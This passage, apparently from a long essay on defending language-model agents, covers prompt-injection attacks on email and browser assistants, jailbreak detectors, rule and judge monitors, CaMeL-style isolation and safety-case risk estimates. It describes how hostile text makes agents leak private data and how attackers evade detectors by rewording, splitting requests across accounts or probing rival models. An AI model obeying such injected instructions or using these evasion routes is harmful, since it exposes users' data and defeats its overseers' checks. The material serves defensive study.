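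Agents also give the defender an advantage, because a request to use a tool contains the tool's name and details such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary code can check these and block the request, but it can't decide whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous.

### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Shi and colleagues describe a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise and sort unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends an email containing an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Gemini reads the instruction when it fetches the new mail. If the attack works, Gemini calls the tool that sends email and forwards the messages to the attacker.

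A detector on incoming text could remove the hostile email before the model reads it. It would have to recognise the attack from its wording, but many honest emails also contain instructions, such as a request to forward a document to the team. A threshold low enough to catch subtle attacks will also remove some legitimate mail.

If the detector misses an email containing injected instructions, a model trained to ignore them may still summarise the email without following them. The user loses nothing when this works. But the defence depends on the model's judgement, and an attacker who finds wording that defeats it can send the same email to thousands of people.

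When the model asks to send a message, a fixed rule can compare the recipient with the user's contacts and block anything addressed to a stranger, however the hostile email is worded. But the rule covers only the routes its author thought of. In one of Google's test scenarios, private data leaks through the description of a shared calendar event, which a rule about email recipients would not cover.

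A permission limit removes a route that an attack could use. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need a tool for sending it, though without one it can't send replies for the user. If the assistant does need to send mail, the system can show the user each message and its recipient and wait for approval. When the user has asked only for a summary, a request to approve an email to a stranger ought to look odd, provided the user reads it.

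Detectors can check an agent's actions as well as incoming text. Google tested one that reads the user's request and the model's response, but not the email, and flags responses that are implausible given the request, such as forwarding an inbox when the user asked for a summary. Because the detector never reads the email, an attacker has less chance to mislead it.

### Trained resistance with detectors around it

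In its tests, Google counted an attack as successful only if Gemini correctly called a tool with the private detail the attacker wanted, such as a passport number. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attacks worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations. Finding effective wording cost less than $10.

Detectors gave Gemini 2.0 only moderate protection. The best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a filter that flags improbable text, with the filter set to a 1% false positive rate. Across all the defences tested, adaptive attacks did at least as well as general ones in 16 of 24 comparisons.

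Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. Its researchers placed successful attacks in invented conversations and generated responses meant to be safe. They used the detector that reads only the request and the response to discard any response that still followed the attacker. A detector can therefore help to train a model as well as guard it. But the model and the detector may then fail on the same attacks, because subtle failures that the detector misses stay in the training data as examples of good behaviour.

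The training worked well against attacks made of random-looking text but much less well against fluent ones. In the email scenario, the strongest attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, whose tool Google had left out of the training data, the rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Tests with old attacks built against Gemini 2.0 made the training look much more effective, with the success rate falling from 92% to 18%.

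Shi and colleagues also tried the trained model with a second defence, a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this cut the strongest attack's success from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning accounted for most of the drop and the training added a little. The warning is not a detector, and it could also block legitimate disclosures, such as giving a passport number to the user's own travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning and the detectors work better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than they would against longer attacks.

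Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more direct evidence about detectors. In the coding and computer-use tests, the detectors were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All the models in the table could reason before acting.

| Test and model | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
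|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

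In coding and computer use, moving to a more resistant model helped more than adding probes to the old one. The coding comparison overstates Opus 5's advantage, because the attacking program had learned on earlier models. In the browser, adding detectors helped more than changing models. Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed in one scenario, compared with 11 for Opus 5 without it. Mythos 5, a very capable model, resisted these browser attacks poorly, and nearly all its protection came from the detectors.

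Anthropic says that auto mode's two detectors fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. It is plausible that they would make different mistakes for this reason, but the results can't confirm it because they cover the detectors only in combination. A message that resembles ordinary work and asks for an ordinary-looking action could get past both. Even if there were no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

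A detector's quality matters as much as its position. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A developer who tested only the original safeguards might have concluded that detectors were hardly worth running.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Most attackers would be noticed if they tried 200 times against one person,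 but they could also reach 200 people with a single email.

Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports prompt injection tests only for known attacks against connectors, according to VentureBeat, so most of Anthropic's figures have no OpenAI equivalent there.

### Fixed rules and model judges

The browser results do not show how much two different checks on an agent's behaviour overlap. Yang measured this for checks on outgoing actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Yang assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent, so each check examines only the proposed action, not how the agent came to propose it.

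One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules, each a pattern to match in the text of the action. The other four layers were judges, general language models that Yang prompted to rate each action's risks and give a verdict. One judge missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). A second judge had the same miss rate but caught 30 of those 59. The rules alone missed 75 actions (13.4%) but caught 52 of the 59 that the first judge missed.

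The two judges together missed 5.2% of the dangerous actions, compared with 1.1% if their failures had been independent. Although the rules were less accurate than the second judge, the rules and the first judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures had been independent.

A likely reason is that rules and judges work differently. A rule that matches a destructive command blocks it every time, even if a judge might mistake the command for routine maintenance. A judge might flag copying a customer database to a personal account as theft when no rule covers that command. Two judges both interpret what an action means, so a misleading action is more likely to fool both.

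Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. On Yang's scale of multiplication-equivalent layers, where two independent layers count as 2, pairs of the original judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek scored between 1.26 and 1.34. Pairs that combined the rules with one of the original judges scored between 1.86 and 2.09.

Yang also took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that an added layer caught after all three had missed them. In total, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat an action as missed if a judge referred it to a person. If referrals count as caught, the rules still lead, but only by 31 to 21.

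Adding rules did not always improve protection. A pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combined system caught nothing new. All four judges had already caught almost every action that the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions caught as many as nine that sets of three judges had missed.

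The rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and had added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of these two collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covers subjects such as cloud identities and software supply chains. If a judge missed 10% of the dangerous actions in the third collection, adding rules that fail independently of it would reduce the joint miss rate only to 5.3%, about as much as adding a second judge whose misses overlap with the first's.

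Every layer missed most of a set of dangerous shell scripts from another research team. On those scripts, the rules' overlap with the judges was about midway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. Even on the main data, Yang's formal tests did not establish independence, so the study is best read as having detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

No attacker adapted to these defences either. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which would leave the judge as the only working layer. Rules with public wording are especially vulnerable.

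Rules also cause false alarms. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of the flagged actions were the same, so a system that stopped at either alarm would have interrupted 28 actions, or 11%. Some of these were commands written to resemble attacks, so ordinary work should trigger fewer alarms.

### Limiting damage without recognising the attack

A rule that looks for dangerous commands is still a kind of recognition. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and some researchers have therefore designed agents that limit the damage even when nothing recognises the attack. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, sets out how it works:

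1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns what the plan asks for, such as a summary or a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
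4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

When the user asks the email assistant for a summary, the plan is to fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise it and display the result. The hostile email can't add a step that forwards messages, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading that email.

Separating the two models is not enough if the plan itself includes sending something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Maria's latest email. The plan needs that address, and hostile text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The labels deal with this through a policy such as

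allow send(*recipient*, *document*) only if *recipient* ∈ Readers(*document*)

The attacker is not among the contract's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send it. Neither model has to notice anything suspicious.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against tool-using agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or filtering the agent's tools.

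Detection still has several uses in such a system. A hostile email can make the quarantined model write a false summary, such as one with the wrong bank details for an invoice. The plan runs exactly as written and breaks no policy, but the user may pay the wrong person. A detector on incoming text might catch the email.

CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted. If someone asks an agent to write and send fraudulent emails, the privileged model may plan the task as asked, so refusal training and misuse detectors are still necessary. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. A user who asks an assistant to deal with whatever the morning's emails require wants the emails to influence its actions. The developer then has to either refuse the task or loosen the separation between the emails and the plan, which means relying more on detectors.

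Companies already combine these approaches. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses strengthened system prompts, spotlighting and a detection product called Prompt Shields. The company has also developed FIDES, which tracks untrusted data through an agent and applies fixed policies to it. Shi and colleagues recommend using designs such as CaMeL alongside model training.

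### Asking the user

A policy that denies every doubtful action will stop some legitimate work, so the system can ask the user for approval instead. But people stop reading requests they almost always approve. If an assistant sends 40 messages a day and asks about each one, the user sees 14,600 requests a year, and perhaps one of them is hostile.

Rules and detectors can reduce how often an assistant asks the user to approve a message. Suppose it sends 40 messages a day and asks only when the recipient is new or a detector fires. If this happens for 2% of messages, the user sees 292 requests a year, fewer than one a day, and is more likely to give each one proper attention. However, a hostile message that triggers neither check is sent without approval, so the gain depends on how well the checks work.

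The code that intercepts the tool call should produce the confirmation request and show the actual recipient and content. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can describe an attack as routine. OpenAI's confirmation policy relies on the agent to ask, so an injection that takes over the agent could also stop it from asking.

Yang's results show that the miss rate can depend heavily on human reviewers. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review and wrongly passed another 8. The miss rate would be 1.4% if reviewers stopped every referred action, about 3% if they stopped 80% of them, and 9.8% if they stopped none. The study included no human reviewers, so it offers no evidence about which figure is realistic.

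### Defences that break one another

Adding a defence can weaken an agent in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with its usual fallback to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark, but every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the system card.

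This fits the results for Opus 4.8 in the table above. A less capable fallback model may also be easier to hijack. An agent that switches models halfway through a task still has access to the user's files and accounts. The developer could choose a fallback model that resists injection as well as the original does, or withdraw the riskier permissions at the switch.

Defences can also break each other through ordinary programming mistakes. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences for an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. An attacker who gets a false note into memory can influence the agent long after the original message has gone. The defences were a filter for known attack phrases, a check on where text came from, a model that looks for suspicious messages before the agent stores them, and a reranker that judges stored memories each time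 the agent retrieves them.

Bhowmik combined all four by wrapping them around one another, which cut the reranker off from the memory store and made it fail on every question. The fault was easy to find because the program crashed, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the reranker had instead silently stopped checking memories, it could have looked as though it had found nothing wrong.

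The study used only harmless conversations, so it measures how much the defences disrupt normal use but not how much harm they prevent. The reranker discarded 2.2% of the memories it judged. Because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 discarded memories, only two contained anything that justified discarding them. The reranker judged each memory as a short note, without the question or the original conversation, which may explain some of these mistakes.

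Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the four defences, though the study was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. False positives can be a much bigger problem for an agent than that increase. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which one detector's false positives cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

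To catch silent failures, Bhowmik checked the log of every run to see whether each defence had given exactly one verdict on every message or memory it was supposed to judge. A developer can run the same check on a live agent without knowing whether any of the traffic is hostile.

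## Learning from what detectors catch

Developers can also learn what attackers are trying from logs of a detector's verdicts. Refusal training doesn't produce such a record by itself, because a refusal looks like any other answer until something classifies it. Developers of the other defences therefore rely on detectors for much of their information about new attacks.

Turning a flag into better protection takes several steps:

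1. A detector flags an exchange, and the system stores it with the model's answer.
2. A slower model or a person separates true flags from false ones. If only about 2% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, a detector that skipped this step would learn mostly from its own mistakes.
3. Software groups similar cases, so that fifty copies of one jailbreak count as one problem and a new technique stands out.
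4. A language model writes variants of each confirmed jailbreak, along with harmless requests in the same style.
5. The developer retrains the detector on the old and new examples, then resets its threshold to keep the false positive rate within a limit.
6. The developer adds the cases to the refusal training of a later model.

False flags also go into the training data as harmless examples, much as Anthropic added harmless uses to the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier.

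Retraining a detector can take hours, while a change to refusal training usually has to wait for a new model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining the model can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, so the developer has far more to retest than with a detector.

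A rushed detector update can raise the false positive rate. If the rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, the detector flags 50,000 of every ten million harmless exchanges instead of 5,000. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) cites security companies whose faulty updates broke their customers' systems. It recommends running each new version in shadow beside the old one, moving traffic over gradually and keeping the old version ready so it can be restored immediately.

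GPT-5.6 is an example of the slower route. OpenAI added biology training examples near the boundaries where earlier models had refused too little or too much. Without its monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless biology requests in a test set, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

### Learning from a single example

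The loop is useful only if a detector can learn an attack from a few cases, before many people have used it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known types of jailbreak and three protected models. They gave each defence as few as one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per type, applying the same technique to other harmful requests.

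Five defences used these variants in different ways. The most effective was a guard model that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on the variants and on harmless chats. Given one example of each attack type, it cut the success of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%. It cut the success of altered versions, meant to imitate attackers adapting to the defence, by 93.6%. Text-matching rules also worked well on the original types but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

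The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate against the fine-tuned guard was 12% when it was trained on the observed examples alone and about 1.3% when it was also trained on all the variants. Variants written by the strongest model reduced the success rate by about 40% compared with those written by the weakest.

Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before the update. But the harmless chats in training and testing came from the same collection, so the guard may raise more false alarms on other traffic. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the updated guard. The experiment also starts after the developer has noticed a successful jailbreak, and noticing it may be the hardest part.

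### Detectors that retrain as attacks change

To study a longer period, Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, it learned from correct labels for all the earlier data, which would require people to label everything. In another, the detector labelled each week's requests itself and trained on those labels as though they were correct.

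| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector could train on its own labels because the attacks changed slowly. Each week, the previous week's detector could still recognise most of the new jailbreaks, and each round of retraining adapted it a little more. However, the detector had to be good to begin with. With only one initial week of human labels, recall was 97.3% at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% for a detector that kept receiving correct labels. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about worked slightly worse than never retraining.

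The dataset probably makes the task look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by pairing only 76 distinct prompts with different harmful requests, so many prompts appeared repeatedly. They sampled the prompts according to their popularity on a public website. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to corrupt its labels.

The method's main weakness is detecting unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A detector that misses a new attack labels it harmless, so the next round of training can reinforce the mistake.

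They built a second detector to find such attacks by their effects. When an answer looks harmful, this active monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, then tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the jailbreak as universal. The monitor caught 51% of the successful prompts from one new attack and 79% from the other. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the original dataset and can only start after a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them.

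### An update loop in production

Later systems have tried to detect unfamiliar attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, and it forgot little of what it had learned before.

A harmful request can look entirely ordinary, however. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that AdaptiveGuard never began to adapt to two kinds of misinformation because nothing about the text looked unusual. Their own system updates a small guard model sold by the security company Sangfor. It looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and scores each conversation *x* by its average distance from the ten nearest training examples:

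*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′)))

Here φ turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two conversations are similar. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data and groups them. When a group reaches 30 conversations, a person decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. In practice, customers still found most new categories of harm. One bank, for example, noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through. Staff collected new jailbreaks from customer reports, internal tests and public research.

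Once a person confirms a problem, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the guard can't succeed by flagging every mention of it. The system then runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and a sample of the easy ones.

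The easy examples matter because a guard's mistakes on a new threat tend to be of one kind, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. Before its update, the guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, while for role-play jailbreaks it flagged 67% of harmless requests. After the gambling update, it caught 98.9% of harmful requests and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy examples, it caught 89.9% and flagged 8.8%.

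An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours to do one by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training examples.

The rule for releasing an update doesn't limit false positives on ordinary traffic. It requires only a high score on the new threat, using a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and no large drop on earlier threats. A false positive rate of 1.5% may be acceptable on a test about gambling, but across all traffic it would be thirty times the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's classifiers.

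Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the human check at the start. Without it, an attacker could send misleading examples into the loop and teach the guard to ignore an attack or to block harmless users.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its defence without retraining. It periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to collections that the defence consults. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses the protected model's internal representations to detect when incoming attacks, taken together, have changed enough to need attention. It warns that an ordinary statistical test is no longer valid if someone checks it at every step and stops at the first alarm, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

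### Looking for attacks before users find them

Besides learning from attacks detected in live traffic, a developer can attack its own system to find examples before outsiders use them. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used 700,000 GPU hours before GPT-5.6's release and continues while the model is in use. When the search or an outside tester finds a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, strengthens the safeguards and tries the attack again.

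OpenAI has since added GPT-Red, a model that learns to find new attacks by repeatedly attacking a defending model. It is currently best at prompt injection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, which can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. It then ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers.

Attack reports don't always lead to retraining. In 2025, OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK AI Security Institute. Some led to changes in the product, some to fixes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. A detector can also recognise an attack while a programming error lets the answer through, as happened in Anthropic's early prototype.

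Automated testing finds only the weaknesses that its attackers can reach. The Institute's testers kept finding others in GPT-5.6, so a developer needs both people and programs to look for attacks.

### Detection across many requests

An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look acceptable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that such attacks could evade detectors that read one prompt at a time. Detectors that read a user's whole stream of requests showed more promise.

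Repeated attempts also give a detector more chances to catch an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 50 attempts to find a working jailbreak, and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging each of the 49 failures. On average, the detector will flag about 44 of them (49 × 0.9) before the attacker succeeds. The chance that it misses all of the first five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

If the developer bans an account at its fifth flag, each account lasts about 5 / 0.9 = 5.6 failed attempts. The attacker loses about eight accounts before finding the jailbreak. If each replacement takes two days to set up, the bans add 16 days. The developer also has dozens of examples of the attack before it works, while the guard in Rapid Response needed only one of each type.

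This calculation assumes that each failure has the same independent chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that there are ten styles of attack, and the detector always flags nine of them and never flags the other. If equal numbers of attackers use each style, the average detection rate is still 90%, but one attacker in ten can make all 50 attempts without being flagged.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over new accounts, so that no account gets enough flags to reach the limit. They can practise on another company's model, or on one they run themselves, and then try only the attacks that seem likely to work on the target. The target's developer never sees most of the failures, although an attack that works elsewhere still has to get past that developer's detectors.

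*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a service can't reliably link an attacker's accounts, detectors based on request histories can't both stop attacks split across those accounts and keep false blocks low. Stronger identity checks would help link accounts but would exclude some honest users and reduce everyone's privacy.

Keeping histories also creates privacy risks. Conversations may include medical details or business secrets, and stored copies can leak or be read by staff. A developer can limit these risks by keeping only the date and category of each flag. That is enough to count flags on an account, but not to group similar attacks or retrain a detector.

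Consent rules can also leave gaps in the training data. When OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content, it included only users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. An attacker can easily opt out, so a training loop that followed the same rule could miss the conversations that would be most useful to train on.

### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

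Flags, bans and updates mostly slow an attacker down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from that delay. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example concerns novices who would need weeks of help to cause large-scale harm.

Testers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes to get. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account to their totals. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

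The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making the same progress take longer:

*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*)

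An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day spends *r*/*Q* days on a model without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers from an AI model and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. With safeguards, finding a jailbreak takes another 20 days, and each of six bans adds three days. The total delay, *E*, is 38 days, so the project takes 68. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, that 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 68, and that those who persist have a 5% chance of success. Expected successes are then 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year without safeguards and 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 with them. If 0.02 a year would have occurred without any AI model, the model adds 0.18 a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. Multiplying these figures by *D*, the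 harm per success, gives the added harm.

The estimate has to stay current, because one person may publish a jailbreak that everyone can use. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Sangfor's experience suggests that daily updates are realistic for a small guard model, but much less realistic for a leading language model. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who responds within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

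Those three months depend on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious damage, and they leave the problem of fast-moving threats unsolved. In the model, lost time is also the only effect of the safeguards, and the inputs rely heavily on expert judgement. The model may be most useful for showing which estimates matter most, such as how long a banned user needs to return.

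### Training each defence on what the other misses

Once a developer has records from both defences, it can use the failures of one to train the other. It would train the detector mainly on requests that the model answers, and the model on requests that the detector misses. Suppose it tests each defence separately on 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Detector flags | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 850 | 50 |
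| Model answers | 60 | 40 |

The easiest cases to collect are the 110 on which the two defences disagree. The developer can train the model to refuse the 60 that only the detector caught, and train the detector to flag the 50 that only the model refused. If each defence learns only these cases, the model's failures fall from 100 to 40 and the detector's from 90 to 40. But both defences now fail on the same 40 requests, which already got past both, so together they stop no more than before.

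The exchange helps the stack only if the lessons carry over to some of the 40 cases that neither defence flags, or if the developer finds those cases another way. Ming and colleagues make the same criticism of guards that rely on a second classifier to find their gaps, since an attack that both miss goes unnoticed. Bounty programmes, human testers and customer reports can supply some of the missing cases.

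A second detector that works differently can supply examples that the first one misses. Piet and colleagues had the active monitor relabel everything that the retrained detector had classified as harmless. Recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. This is weak evidence because very few jailbreaks remained to be caught, and the test didn't involve refusal training.

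Shared blind spots can arise even without joint training. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of detectors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, with no attacker trying to defeat them. A loop that collects only flagged and refused requests would gather mostly bluntly worded examples, and could strengthen the model's and detectors' shared reliance on blunt wording. Karne's remedy was to train on several wordings under both labels, but someone first had to work out that wording was the problem.

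If both defences train on attack variants written by the same language model, both may miss the kinds of attack that model doesn't write. The developer can reduce this risk by using different models to write the variants and training each defence on different cases. It can also keep some attacks out of all training and count how many get past both defences after each round. If each defence misses fewer attacks but that count stays the same, the two are probably learning to catch the same attacks.

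## How much of the defence a separate detector can carry

A developer also has to decide how much to rely on each layer of defence. One option is to rely mostly on a detector outside the model to control what reaches the user, and to leave the model as helpful as possible.

The most practical argument for relying on a separate detector is that detectors are quicker to update than models. Another is that training a model on known attacks may not protect it in new settings. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that what a model learned from successful attacks in ordinary text, for example, did not reliably carry over to computer code.

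A separate detector also lets one model serve different users under different restrictions, as with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic had trained Fable's restrictions into the weights the two share, it would have needed a second model for the organisations that use Mythos.

Detectors can also learn narrower rules than the models they protect. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the version with no safety training made the best classifier. Their explanation is that ordinary safety training teaches a broad notion of harm, which might include any talk of explosives, and that this interferes with learning a precise rule about chemical weapons.

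The drawback is more mistakes on difficult material. The improved classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the small ones were probably not capable enough at chemistry.

### What Anthropic measured

Cunningham and colleagues go further in a footnote, stating that "classifier robustness is the primary determinant of overall system robustness", which they credit Sharma and colleagues with showing. The claim supports their comparison of the exchange classifier, which guarded Claude Opus 4, with the older pair of classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

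The most direct evidence in the 2025 paper is a test on a random tenth of the prompts from the first bounty programme. An attack counted as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
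| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Adding both classifiers cut the success rate by a factor of 28, while refusal training had cut it by only an eighth. But the people who wrote these prompts were attacking a system that already had both refusal training and classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think many of them changed the questions' meaning to get past the safeguards, which would explain why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers. The successful attacks included no well-known jailbreaks that keep an openly harmful request, the kind refusal training might be expected to recognise. The test therefore included few prompts that refusal training might be expected to block.

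It also does not test the classifiers on a model without safety training, which would show how much refusal training adds. The published figures give a rough range for the result. Refusal training stopped about 2% of the attacks. Without it, the classifiers would let through 0.5% of attacks if they caught all of those, and 2.5% if they caught none, assuming they respond in the same way to both models' answers. Refusal training might therefore prevent anywhere from none to four-fifths of the failures that the guarded system would otherwise have.

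The classifiers in the table are from the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version refused about 1.74% and did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

Sharma and colleagues found that, for one Claude model in early 2025, these classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did alone. They didn't test the same classifiers on models with stronger and weaker refusal training, so they didn't show that the choice of model hardly matters. It may matter more now, since GPT-6 Astra refuses many more attacks than its predecessor did.

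### Tramèr's result on adversarial examples

In image recognition, spotting an attack and responding to it correctly are closely linked tasks. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and researchers had widely assumed that detecting them was easier than classifying them correctly.

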